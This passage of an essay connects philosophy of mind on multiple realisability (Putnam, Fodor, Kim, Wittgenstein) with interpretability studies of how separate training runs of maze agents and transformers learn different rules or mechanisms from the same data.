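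The same pattern appeared in language models soon afterwards. Sellam and colleagues tested their 25 BERT models on sentences in which a pronoun might refer to someone with a particular occupation. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, at 62.6 per cent give or take 1.2 points. But the correlation between each model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed.

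The problem also appears in larger and newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six seeds of a speech-recognition model. Their word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that scored best on the first set scored worst on the second. In medical imaging, two seeds of the same model can also differ significantly, so *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence researchers need before they can call one model better than another.

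These studies measure accuracy or bias, and a difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show a difference in goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) connects the two by defining an environment as ambiguous between two goals when they lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment can result in goal misgeneralisation. Like the theorem about rare coin placements, this proof establishes a possibility but doesn't give the share of runs that will end up with each goal. Estimating that share in the maze took hundreds of agents.

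### How far the maze results extend

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may be too simple for the agents to learn any meaningful generalisation. In a 5 by 5 grid with pure colours on black, an agent can succeed by detecting one bright colour channel, so it has little reason to form a concept of a line or of yellow. They expect more complex agents trained on images to show real preferences between colour and shape. If so, the reliance on single channels could be specific to this simple setup, and the more general finding would be that the seed alone can change which of two objects a capable agent pursues.

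Nobody appears to have repeated the seed experiment since 2023. In the closest later work, a maze study by Brown and Young, agents generalised more by shape than by colour, the reverse of the original finding. The mazes, objects and network were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do count against a general rule that such agents prefer colour.

How much an agent favoured colour over shape also depended on the object it was trained on. Brown and Young's agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. They attribute this to some features being more salient to the network than others, with the cross shape the most salient and black, the colour of the maze walls, the least. The averages over many agents support this, but the difference between any two agents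 could also come from their seeds. Brown and Young argue that the many variations in training partly make up for having one seed per agent, since the same shapes and colours recur across agents. That helps with claims about crosses in general, but not with the comparison between these two agents.

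## Pain in humans and octopuses: one mental state, many mechanisms

The maze agents that chose the yellow gem apparently didn't all choose it for the same reason. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about a similar case, in which two animals with very different brains are both in pain. Hilary Putnam introduced it in 1967, in a paper later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He used it to argue against the identity theory, the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O.

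Putnam didn't think the theory that pain is a brain state was absurd. Some philosophers had objected that people know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. He replied that people also know a stove is hot without knowing anything about molecules, and temperature is still mean molecular kinetic energy. He thought the question was empirical and the answer was probably no.

### The octopus

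His argument has five steps:

1. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, every creature in pain must be in that state, and no creature that is incapable of pain could be in it.
2. Identity theorists make the same claim about every psychological state, so a single exception refutes them.
3. Mammals and octopuses can both be hungry.
4. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger is very probably different in the two.
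5. So the identity theory is very probably false.

The first step is demanding for the identity theorist, who must identify pain with a state that is possible in mammals, reptiles and molluscs and that also occurs in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

The fourth step is a conjecture about biology, and Putnam himself gave some evidence against it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells, yet they have virtually the same structure. Evolution might likewise have produced the same physical basis for pain in every creature that feels it. Putnam thought this was possible but "ambitious". He also saw that an identity theorist could define a new brain state, "the mammal's state or the octopus's state", and identify hunger with it. He wrote that this "does not have to be taken seriously" but didn't explain why, and much of the later debate is about whether he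 was entitled to dismiss it.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. He modelled an organism as a machine described by a table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory inputs. Two animals have the same functional organisation if one table fits both, whatever their internal states are made of. But many tables can fit a single system, so two animals can be in "the same functional state" only relative to a particular table.

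He also pointed out that we identify states like thirst by behaviour. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough. Any two animals we call thirsty will therefore seem to have a roughly similar organisation, partly because of how we use the word. Researchers also identify learned goals by behaviour, such as when they say an agent seeks gems based on where it goes. Agents with that label are therefore bound to be alike in some functional respects, but sharing the label is much weaker evidence that they have similar circuits.

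### Money

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to all the sciences other than basic physics. Reductionists expected the laws of these sciences to follow eventually from the laws of physics. Suppose economics has a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. To reduce it, we need a law of physics and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies:

Economics: S₁x → S₂x

Bridge laws: S₁x ↔ P₁x and S₂x ↔ P₂x

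Physics: P₁x → P₂x

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". He accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills and others signing a cheque. The physical term P₁ would have to cover all of these and every other form that money could take. Fodor thought that only a "wildly disjunctive" description could do so, meaning a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". He denied that exchanges of money are a physical kind, and he expected psychology to relate to neurology as economics relates to physics.

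He therefore allowed the bridge to be a list:

S₁x ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Each physical form of S₁ usually leads, by its own physical law, to some physical form of S₂. When one doesn't, the result is an exception to the law of economics but not to any law of physics. Fodor thought this was why psychological laws have exceptions, and why explaining an exception usually requires a lower-level description. Generalisations about trained agents may have exceptions for the same reason. For example, Agent-439's mechanism presumably explains why it was an exception in the maze.

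Fodor also gave a reason for rejecting the "or" states that Putnam had dismissed. He suggested that natural kinds are roughly the classes that appear in laws, and that joining two of them with "or" needn't produce another. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

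### Jade

Jaegwon Kim agreed that mixed lists make poor kinds, and used the point against Fodor. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compares pain to jade. People once thought jade was a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then learn that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that the pieces we have seen don't support a prediction that the next piece of jade will be green, since it could be nephrite.

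If mixed kinds were projectible, evidence would be too easy to get. Every F that is G is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G". If such instances confirmed that generalisation, they would also confirm that all Hs are G, which follows from it, even if nobody had examined an H.

Suppose that pain is realised by neural state Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians. According to many functionalists, to be in pain is to have some state that fills the pain role. If only these three states fill it, then being in pain is the same thing as being in Nh or Nr or Nm. This leaves Fodor with a dilemma. If this list of states is too mixed to appear in laws, so is pain, and there can be no general science of pain. If pain can appear in laws, so can the list, and Fodor loses his reason for thinking psychology is irreducible.

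Kim thinks pain is probably too varied in its mechanisms to support general laws. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This is true because of how the human brain is wired, and Martians are wired differently, so the human evidence gives us no reason to expect the same of them. Psychology would then split into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on. David Lewis had already argued in 1969 that identity claims apply only within a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the example that two different numbers can each be "the winning lottery number" if one won this week and the other last week. Similarly, pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs.

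One objection is that Kim's argument would rule out legitimate kinds such as emerald, since we can divide emeralds into African and non-African ones. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, so the colour of one is evidence about the colour of the other. Jade's two forms do differ in those respects. To tell whether a kind is projectible, we therefore need to know how much its realisers differ, not just that it has several.

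A better objection is that very different realisers sometimes obey the same law. Temperature is realised differently in a gas than in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, but a hot solid will warm a cold gas just as a hot gas will. Kim is more convincing if he is read as asking for a reason to expect different mechanisms to behave alike. Fodor took this challenge seriously and, while defending his view against Kim, asked "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) used the question as the title of a paper on the dispute.

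### How coarsely to describe a brain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected to an earlier part of the argument, the claim that humans and octopuses are in the same mental state but different brain states, in a conference paper, *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), and a longer article of the same name (1999). They point out that neuroscientists divide brains into areas partly by psychological function, rather than classifying them by physical-chemical states, and compare species as they do so. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the human cortex, with 47 areas, drew on work with 55 species, and he gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Researchers still learn about human vision by studying macaques. Brain-imaging studies average over many people, and would find nothing if each person's brain performed the task differently.

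Bechtel and Mundale think the octopus argument looks convincing because it describes minds in less detail than brains. Hunger counts as the same state in humans and octopuses only if we ignore what they eat and how they look for it. If we described their brains in as little detail, those might match too, and if we described both minds and brains in fine detail, neither would match. The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison, and Putnam didn't specify a purpose.

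Most of their evidence concerns related species. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their article, argues that this is the wrong sort of evidence. Humans and macaques inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we would expect the areas to be similar even if vision could work in other ways. The relevant cases are traits that evolved separately, like the octopus's eye. Among trained systems, models fine-tuned from one base model are like related species. Runs that start from different random weights are closer to separate evolution, so finding the same mechanism in them is better evidence that the task requires it.

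It is also unclear how to keep the level of detail constant. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog reply to Bechtel and Mundale, notes that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, but that it is hard to say what the matching series for the brain would be. It is similarly unclear which description of a neural network would be exactly as coarse as "seeks the dock".

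### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two realisers count as different only if they differ in ways that affect how they do the job. He and Thomas Polger later turned this idea into a checklist. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if:

1. one scheme of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind;
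2. another scheme puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second scheme are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the difference between As and Bs is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

The third condition sounds paradoxical, but corkscrews make it clearer. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever, and another common design has two. The levers pull the cork out, so they are part of what makes each device a corkscrew, and they also distinguish the two designs. This pair meets all four conditions. Two waiter's corkscrews with different-coloured handles fail the third, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. If one handle is slightly longer than the other, the difference does affect the pulling, but corkscrews of a single design vary that much, so the pair fails the fourth.

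Polger and Shapiro conclude that genuine multiple realisation is rarer than most philosophers assume. Octopus brains differ from human brains, but octopus psychology differs from human psychology too, so the two species may not share the same mental state. In a better-known case, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, which suggested that a different part of the brain had taken over the same function. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, and their sight was closest to normal where the auditory cortex had reorganised to resemble the visual cortex.

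Levin (2016), reviewing Polger and Shapiro's book, accepts their checklist but worries that they find identity too easily. If auditory and visual cortex can count as the same type of brain structure because their cells are arranged similarly, the type may really be a functional one. She makes the same point about machines, where Polger and Shapiro say we can't just assume that a machine with a mind like ours would have relevantly different processing units. Levin replies that if electronic circuits can be relevantly similar to neurons, this looks more like multiple realisation than identity. *The case for multiple realization in biology* (2018) also adopts an updated form of Polger and Shapiro's criterion, and argues that biology contains more genuine cases of multiple realisation than they allow. Polger acknowledges in his 2024 entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* that most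 philosophers still side with Putnam and Fodor against reduction.

The checklist also works for trained networks. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so it matters no more than repainting a corkscrew's handle. Two warehouse robots that steer by the same rule but brake at slightly different distances also differ only in a minor detail. If one robot plans its route on a stored map and the other steers by whatever is in view, they probably meet all four conditions. To find out whether real networks ever meet them, researchers have to look inside the networks, as they did with models trained to match brackets.

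### Neural networks as realisers

Putnam and Fodor had to imagine their artificial minds, but McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that neural networks are now the most plausible examples of human mental capacities realized in another material. They admit that showing this for any particular network and capacity will take more work, and they focus mainly on what would follow if it were true.

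McGrath and Russin accept that if psychological kinds have many realisers, those kinds aren't identical to kinds of brain state. Philosophers often conflate this with the further claim that psychologists can therefore ignore the brain, which McGrath and Russin reject. Chess is multiply realisable, since people can play it with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game on an ordinary board would learn a lot from seeing that the pieces in the front row look alike, because they are all pawns and move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide that clue, but it is still useful on an ordinary board.

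According to McGrath and Russin, both sides in the older debate made this mistake. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as mere implementations of processes that psychologists could describe without them. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction. Since neuroscience is useful to psychology, they concluded that mental states aren't multiply realised. McGrath and Russin add that Bechtel and Mundale's coarsely defined brain areas won't save the identity theory once machines are included. If "prefrontal cortex" covered anything that does the prefrontal cortex's job, including a silicon circuit, it would be the kind of functional state Putnam had in mind.

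McGrath and Russin compare networks with people, but their argument also applies to comparisons between networks. Even if a goal could have many mechanisms, examining a trained agent's circuits can help establish its goal. That clue may be missing in the next run, as in the coconut example.

There seems to be no direct reply to McGrath and Russin in print, but two later papers make relevant distinctions. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) separates multiple realisability, in which one medium performs a function in different ways, from medium flexibility, in which different media perform it. Two runs of one training program share a medium, so they can differ only in how they use it, while a human and a network may differ in both respects. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that a function may be possible in many materials without being possible in every architecture.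 The fewer ways there are to do a task, the more likely separate runs are to find the same one.

### From one run to the next

Kim's question about Martians also applies to trained agents. Suppose robots A and B both seek the dock but use different mechanisms. If engineers discover that A drives in circles when it can see two docks, should they expect B to do the same?

In the maze, many agents that made the same choice when the line was red made different choices when it was green, so a researcher who generalized from one agent's green-line test would have been wrong about many of the others. Like "jade", "prefers yellow" was a single label for different things, and the differences affected what the agents did in the next test. The researchers also knew less about the agents than a mineralogist knows about jade, because they could only infer the mechanisms from the agents' choices.

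Some findings should carry over even when the mechanisms differ, because training gives us the kind of reason that Kim asks for. It rewarded A and B for reaching the dock in the training levels and changed their weights until they did. If A is good at reaching docks in new rooms of the same kind, B probably is too. Training doesn't give engineers that reason to expect A and B to behave alike in rooms of a different kind, or after the engineers edit a few weights. In those cases they need another reason, such as evidence that A and B share a mechanism or that the network's design pushes every run towards the same behaviour.

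Kim would sort the agents by mechanism and generalise only within each group. He allows that even members of one biological species may not share one physical basis for pain, and in the worst case each training run would be its own group. But different weights alone don't put two runs in different groups, just as coming from different mines doesn't make two emeralds different minerals.

How many groups there are can also depend on the level of description. Researchers who trained networks to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2) found different circuits and disagreed about whether the networks had learned the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the circuits all carry out one algorithm at a more abstract level. An engineer can start from that algorithm to work out how another of these networks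 gets its answers, but must still find the network's particular circuit to disable it.

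## The bracket-matching models: one rule, several mechanisms

In the maze, researchers had to infer each agent's mechanism from its choices. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside simpler systems. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well.

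Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up in order, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

Equal count: o(n) = c(n)

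Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The string)( separates them:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it is true under the equal-count rule. It is false under the nesting rule because its third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket left to match.

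In training, half the strings satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings of a kind not seen in training, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model's score was the share of these strings it labelled false, so a model that always followed the equal-count rule would score 0 per cent and one that always followed the nesting rule would score 100 per cent.

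Li and colleagues trained models with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, using three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five seeds for the initial weights and three orders of the data. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

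### Clusters of runs

When Li and colleagues plotted the models by their answers to the test strings, they found a cluster for each rule and a small third cluster. They conclude that following a rule is all or nothing.

The scores support this only in part. They do form clusters, but many runs fall outside them. Sixty-six models labelled every test string true, as equal count requires. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90 per cent of the strings false, but only three labelled all of them false. On a looser measure, 53 per cent of the runs settled on one of the two rules, meaning that their scores reached 20 per cent or less, or 80 per cent or more, and stayed there with almost no exceptions.

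The 18 models in the third cluster labelled a test string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have been only 75 per cent accurate there, getting every true string right but only half the false ones. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, which rule these models follow depends on whether the string is familiar.

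Much of the variety among the 270 models came from their design. One-layer models never learned nesting, for example, and two-layer models learned it most often. But changing only the initial weights or only the data order could also move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

Researchers had already seen such splits in fine-tuned BERT models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 runs that all scored about 84 per cent on examples like those in their training data. Their accuracy on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the runs that used syntax and the runs that relied on shared words lay in separate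 low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

### Heads that predict the rule

An attention head gives each symbol in a string a weight and passes on more information from symbols with higher weights. The bracket models give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined the weights there. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. A head is hierarchical if its weights separate violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both.

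There are two main kinds of attention head. Violation-detecting heads give the most weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do the same if the string ends on a violation, but otherwise give the most weight to the other positions. In `())(`, only the third symbol is a violation, so a violation-detecting head would give it the most weight, and a sign-matching head would give the most weight to the other three.

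Among the models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had only violation-detecting heads, 8 per cent had both and 2 per cent had neither.

These heads are a good sign of how a model will treat new strings. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96 per cent leaned towards nesting, labelling more than half the test strings false. But 32 per cent of the models that leaned towards nesting had no such head. The heads also provide information that a model's design does not. Li and colleagues tested predictions on a combination of depth and weight decay that they had left out of the fitting. Predictions based on design ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while those based on the heads did so 73 per cent of the time.

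### Heads that work against it

To check whether the heads produce the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They made every head weight all symbols equally and reran the test.

Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, as expected if those heads help implement the rule. Models with sign-matching heads got better because those heads had been suppressing the rule, even though having one made a model more likely to follow it. The same happened when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

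This result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. When heads were instead classified on familiar strings, ablation tended to worsen nesting in both groups. So the 81 per cent figure doesn't mean that 81 per cent of these models had a head that worked against the rule.

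Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, so someone who tested only those strings could easily have concluded that the heads did nothing.

Many models that lean towards nesting lack a hierarchical head, and one kind of hierarchical head can work against nesting. The head is still evidence that a model has the nesting rule. But if sharing a goal means sharing an internal feature, the head is a weak candidate for that feature. A defender of this view could reply that the nesting models share some other feature that nobody has found yet. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, in which case whatever causes the side effect would be a better candidate.

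### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

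All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but their results on new ones again formed two clusters. The models had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so design can't explain the split.

In a separate set of 79 models, 59 had an attention head that picked out the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The published rates imply that about 45 of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. Ablating the heads changed the average score by less than a percentage point, so ablation gave no evidence that they supported or suppressed the rule in these models. Li and colleagues therefore treat the suppression they found in the bracket models as proof that suppression can happen, not as a general finding.

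### Are these different realisers?

Under Polger and Shapiro's criteria, two systems perform the same function in different ways only if they differ in the features that perform it, and by more than ordinary variation. Suppose two bracket models both reject badly nested strings, and differ only in that one has a sign-matching head that works against the rule. That head is more like a defect in the same mechanism than a second mechanism.

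A better candidate is a pair in which one model relies on a violation-detecting head and the other has no hierarchical head. The first model's head helps it reject badly nested strings, so the second must reject them another way. Earlier work had shown that this is possible, because a transformer can check nesting even when its heads weight all symbols equally. But Li and colleagues didn't work out how the models without hierarchical heads do it. The two models may also follow slightly different rules. If each rejects 90 per cent of the test strings, they could disagree about as many as 20 per cent of them.

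*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a smaller difference between runs. Its two-layer models had to supply the right type of closing bracket, and they usually used attention in the second layer to look up the matching opening bracket. Cutting the link to that bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task. A model trained from one extra seed did about as well, but its specialised attention was in the first layer. This is hardly a new mechanism if the first layer performs the same lookup.

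Sharma and colleagues could also read the depth of nesting from a network's activations, but deleting the directions that encoded it there had almost no effect on the answers. Deleting the same directions from the inputs to the attention calculation did disrupt the lookup, so whether the information seems to matter depends on where one deletes it.

### Mechanisms in retrained language models

The differences between runs can be larger in language models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their seeds. All ten completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

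He and colleagues copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a prompt with one answer into a prompt with another, and checked whether the model switched answers. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that made it switch more than 90 per cent of the time. Two runs needed one head, four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three heads. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

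The 90 per cent threshold exaggerates some of these differences, since a head counts as enough if it succeeds 91 per cent of the time but not 89. But the best single head succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time in one run and 23.6 per cent in another, a gap that doesn't depend on the threshold. The number also changed during training. In the run they followed most closely, it changed 12 times after step 20,000, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

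Three heads in one model might together do what one head does in another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter to the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

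They tried it on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two counted. The sorting designs averaged 0.43 when compared with one another but only 0.01 with the counting designs, so the test measures degrees of similarity. On the task with John and Mary, average scores were at least 0.73 within the Pythia and GPT-2 families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models of different sizes can therefore count as using one algorithm, while runs of a single size use different numbers of heads. These findings are compatible because they describe the models at different levels of detail.

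In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across up to 50 runs of each design, matching each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more consistent across runs than the heads. Weight decay also made the heads more similar across runs, so how much the runs share depends partly on a training setting that may hardly affect performance.

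Two runs may work the same way even if researchers find a different circuit in each, because both runs may contain both circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one circuit could reproduce a single network's behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit identified on one version of a task often fails on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave an early example of networks containing several circuits. It described two algorithms for modular addition, one that adds angles on a circle and one that averages positions on it, and found that networks often ran several imperfect copies of the second at once.

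### Runs that never settle

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied the English-question task throughout training, with 50 seeds for each mix of data. Their models were trained to copy statements as well as form questions. Statements in which a clause interrupts the main one, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", made models more likely to learn the main-clause rule. When the training data contained no such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the rule.

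Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every run, but in some runs accuracy on new sentences swung widely. Qin and colleagues measured this every 2,000 steps by total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy on new sentences at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run whose accuracy changed by 30 percentage points from each checkpoint to the next would have a total variation of 0.3.

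With varied training sentences, stable runs ended with scores near 0 or 100 per cent, so each consistently followed one rule or the other. A run that stayed at 50 per cent would also have counted as stable, so the definition of stability didn't guarantee this result. Scores in other runs kept swinging, and some never settled in 300,000 steps. The scores formed two clear groups only when Qin and colleagues left out the unstable runs.

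Stable runs didn't always learn a general rule, either. When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, models memorised those structures. They applied the main-clause rule to them but couldn't extend it to unfamiliar ones.

This makes the two clusters among the 79 question models harder to interpret. Li and colleagues followed Qin and colleagues' training procedure and tested each model only at step 300,000. A run that was still alternating between rules would have counted under whichever rule it favoured then, and two runs that matched at that step might not have matched 2,000 steps earlier.

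### What would turn a rule into a goal

A classification rule is not a goal. A bracket model gives one answer per string, its answer doesn't affect its next input, and it has no outcome that it could reach in another way. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, it is a device. The question models produce their sentences word by word, but they also have no outcome that they could reach in another way.

To study goals, researchers would have to add actions and obstacles. Suppose an agent edits a string by adding a bracket at the end or deleting the last one, and earns a reward when the string is properly nested. If every training string starts out as only opening brackets, such as `(((`, the numbers of opening and closing brackets first become equal when the string becomes nested. An agent could therefore learn to seek either result. Given `)(`, an agent that seeks equal numbers would leave the string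 alone, while one that seeks nesting would delete both brackets, leaving an empty string.

The researchers would also need to block the agent's usual method. The string `(` can be repaired by adding a closing bracket or by deleting the opening one. If an agent normally adds a bracket but switches to deleting when adding stops working, that is evidence that it is pursuing a result and not just repeating a response. Comparing attention heads across seeds would help show whether the agents share a goal only if the researchers first had this evidence.

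Ablation would be harder to interpret in such an agent. If the agent stopped correcting `)(` after researchers flattened its attention, it might no longer be seeking nested strings, or it might still be seeking them but be unable to tell that `)(` is not nested.

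## What all games have in common: family resemblance and clusters of dispositions

Li and colleagues found no attention head that every nesting model had. But in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that one word can properly apply to many things that have no single feature in common.

### Games and threads

In section 65 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has discussed many uses of language without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and turns to games. Chess and noughts and crosses both have winners, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of what the others have. He calls these overlapping similarities family resemblances. Shawver, in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's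 Philosophical Investigations*, illustrates the idea with four relatives. Al and Jack have the same eyebrows, Elmer and Bob the same ears, and Al and Bob the same smile.

Wittgenstein says it is playing with words to claim that all games share the property of having at least one feature from the list. A thread is strong because its fibres overlap, but it would be odd to say that the overlap itself runs through the whole thread.

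In section 71, Wittgenstein describes "game" as a concept with blurred edges, but it is still useful. We can draw a boundary for a special purpose, but we don't need one to use the word, just as people measured distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. "Stand roughly there" is a perfectly good instruction. Shawver's *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* gives the similar example of telling someone that you will finish at about noon.

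Wittgenstein doesn't claim that every word works like this. He thought "cardinal number" had a strict definition, as Hommen (2025) notes in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*. He also doesn't prove that games have nothing in common. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* lists features that commentators have proposed, such as being an activity or serving human needs, but many things that aren't games share these features.

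Hommen argues that Wittgenstein was mainly interested in what speakers need to know to use a word correctly, and that they don't need to know a definition. If so, the fact that researchers can use "seeks the dock" without defining it doesn't show that dock-seeking agents lack a common mechanism.

### Five robots and five tests

Renford Bambrough formalized the idea in 1961. He imagined five objects with the features ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE and BCDE. Each object lacks a different feature, so any two share three features, but no feature belongs to all five objects.

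The same pattern could occur among trained agents. Suppose developers test five of the warehouse robots in five kinds of unfamiliar room, and a robot passes if it reaches the dock.

| Robot | A: dark dock | B: blocked route | C: moving dock | D: stray lamp | E: repainted dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
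| 4 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

All five robots also reach the dock in the training rooms, but a robot that seeks the lamp would too. None of the five tests identifies a tendency that all the robots have.

Bambrough also thought that if the fourth object were missing, B would still not be the reason the other four share a name, even though they all have it. Ten training runs could likewise miss one kind of robot. If all five kinds are equally likely, the chance of missing at least one is 48 per cent. All ten robots would then pass the same test, and the developers might conclude that passing it is what dock-seekers have in common.

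*Philosophical Investigations 65ff* points out a weakness in this argument. Bambrough can say that B isn't the reason for the name only because he has already given the name to an object without B. Someone might deny that robot 4 seeks the dock, since it gives up whenever something is in the way. The remaining robots would then have a common feature. So the table shows what a family without a common feature would look like, but it can't show that dock-seekers are such a family.

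### Cheap resemblances

Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so resemblance alone seems too weak to define a kind. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, shows that counting shared properties doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that every class of things counts as a property. In a universe of n things, any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out of a class. In a universe of only the five robots and one lamp-seeker, every pair shares 2⁴ = 16 properties, so robot 1 has as much in common with the lamp-seeker as with robot 2.

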